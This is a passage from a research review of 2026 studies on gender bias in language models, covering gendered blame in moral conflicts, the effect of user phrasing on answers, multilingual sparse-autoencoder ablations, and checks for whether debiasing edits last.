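For *Harsher on Male?* (2026), Si, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one, the narrator runs a small beekeeping business with a partner and secretly spends money meant for winter feed. Each scenario has a version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". The researchers gave both versions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

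In conflicts between partners, the models fully blamed male narrators 23 percentage points more often, on average, than female ones. All ten models showed this gap, which ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90.2% of men and 67.9% of women. The models also gave women more sympathy and more explanations that excused their behaviour.

These figures don't isolate the narrator's gender. In the scenarios about couples, the man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend, so swapping the narrator's gender also swaps the gender of the person harmed. In conflicts at work or in public, only the narrator's gender changes, and the gap in full blame shrinks to about 6 points.

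*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using 11,270 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Across four models, making the poster a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

If a model is equally likely to blame the writer or not, the first change lowers the probability of blame from 50% to between 32% and 48%, while the second raises it to between 73% and 90%. Gender changed only a minority of verdicts, presumably because most conflicts aren't so evenly balanced. The gender of the person harmed has the larger effect, which may also explain why Si and colleagues found a bigger gap in conflicts between partners than in public ones.

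The size of that gap is less certain because Si and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to score the answers. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same bias as the other models, and an answer that mentions "your girlfriend" reveals which person is the woman. Replacing such words with neutral ones before scoring would show whether Gemini's scoring widened the gap.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports that six of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, judged abusing a man to be more acceptable than abusing a woman. Eight of the ten showed a gender difference in at least one of the paper's two experiments, but the results often differed between models, and small changes in context seemed to affect them strongly. A correction tuned on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another.

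GRADIEND could easily miss this kind of bias. A weight might make a model's verdict harsher when the victim is a woman without affecting the scores of "she" and "he", and GRADIEND's training would not lead it to change such a weight. An edit could still help indirectly by weakening the information that the victim is a woman. But that information comes from words like "girlfriend" in these scenarios, and GRADIEND's features responded less clearly to other gendered words than to "she" and "he".

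### Wording instead of names

A user's gender can affect an answer even when the prompt contains no gendered words. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied phrasing that earlier research had found more common among women, including hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely".

The researchers collected 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. In the style associated with men, one request reads "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team". The other version begins "Let's compose an email together". The researchers then compared the answers from GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all of which are old by 2026 standards.

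The style associated with women tended to produce text that was easier to read and used simpler words. GPT-4's answers were also less formal for all three types of document. The abstract also describes the answers as shorter, but word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails.

When Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a typical man's or woman's name, the name had no significant effect on the complexity of the answers, but the effect of phrasing remained.

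Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat phrasing as a sign of gender, but the evidence for this is weak. In the small Llama model, a classifier identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, and accuracy for both was highest at layer 5. But two signals can be readable at the same layer without sharing a direction, and Van Koevering and Field describe these two as largely at right angles (orthogonal).

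A simpler explanation, that the model imitates the style of a chatty request, doesn't account for everything. The researchers checked how well measures such as a prompt's readability predicted the same measure in the answer. The prompt measures explained at most 34% of the variation, though a model could pick up on a friendly tone that they miss.

If women hedge more often, they will receive simpler drafts more often, even if the model doesn't detect their gender. Men who write the same way will too. The effect may be smaller in everyday use than in the experiment, because the rewritten prompts combined several of these patterns, while only about 5% of the real requests checked contained hedges and fewer than 1% contained tag questions.

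If the gender and phrasing directions are orthogonal, subtracting the gender direction doesn't change the signal that leads to simpler drafts. Targeting phrasing directly is possible but difficult. When Van Koevering and Field steered Llama along the phrasing direction, the model wrote coherent text only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

### Stereotypes in other languages

A feature found in English may also behave differently in other languages. Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested this for six kinds of stereotypes, including gender, with four sets of sparse autoencoders.

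To find relevant latents, they used ambiguous questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi with a phone, and the question is who finds the phone difficult. They compared each latent's activation on the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") with its activation on the alternative ("grandson"), and kept those with the largest differences. They then set these latents to zero one at a time and measured bias on a separate test in English, Spanish and Dutch.

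For each latent, they calculated how much the effect varied between languages:

variation score = standard deviation of the changes in bias / average size of the changes

A latent counts as stable if its score is below 0.5. If ablating a latent changes bias by −0.10, −0.08 and −0.12 in the three languages, the score is about 0.16. If the changes are −0.10, +0.02 and −0.12, the score is about 0.77, and the latent counts as language-dependent.

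| Autoencoders | Latents active at once | Latents with stable effects across languages | Average change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 50 | 18% | −0.055 |
| Gemma-Scope | About 158 | 6% | −0.016 |
| Llama-Multi | About 10,827 | 7% | +0.0002 |
| Qwen-Multi | About 26,893 | 6% | −0.0008 |

Most latents failed the stability test, and none had stable effects across the kinds of stereotypes. Many ablations increased bias. A latent that responds to a stereotyped answer doesn't necessarily promote it, so an engineer has to measure the direction of the effect in every language where the model will be used.

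Only Llama-Scope shows a clear average reduction in bias, with a significant fall in 9.6% of tests. For the other three sets, the figure was between 1.8% and 4.3%. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce a significant fall in about 2.5% of tests, so the results for those three sets are weak.

Llama-Scope's advantage may come from having only 50 latents active at once. Each has to carry more information, so removing one should have a larger effect. But an autoencoder with few active latents also tends to reconstruct activations less accurately, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues passed the reconstruction on to the rest of the model, as Ahsan and Wallace did. Some of the fall in bias could therefore come from reconstruction error.

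The languages in this study are all well represented in training data. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that some gender patterns are shared across languages. In GPT-5-mini's persuasive writing, gender differences went in the same direction in every language tested, though they varied in size. The differences didn't correlate with gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages. But a shared pattern in the output doesn't guarantee a shared feature inside the model, so researchers still need to test the intervention itself.

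### Model sizes and checks for durability

There is little evidence on larger models. The largest model in the GRADIEND gender experiments has about 3.2 billion weights. Most ablation experiments with sparse autoencoders used models with at most 9 billion. Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder to steer Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size is not public. Karvonen and Marks tested models with up to 27 billion weights, but they used a plain direction in the model's activations instead of a sparse autoencoder. A full GRADIEND for a model of that size would need about 81 billion weights of its own, or 324 GB at four bytes each, plus the memory for training. Pruning it to 10% of its weights would reduce this to about 32 GB, but the pruning test covered only one German feature.

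Anyone who wants to know whether a reduction in gender bias will last could run these checks:

- Fine-tune the edited and unedited models on a task they can learn, using several random seeds, then repeat the bias and language tests.
- Train a new classifier to recover the original model's stereotypes from the edited model's activations, and test it on professions it hasn't seen.
- Measure decisions on long, realistic prompts as well as short ones, and change the gender of each person separately.
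- Vary the user's phrasing as well as names and pronouns.
- Repeat the tests in every language the model will serve.
- After each change, check that the model still continues "Alice said that" with "she".
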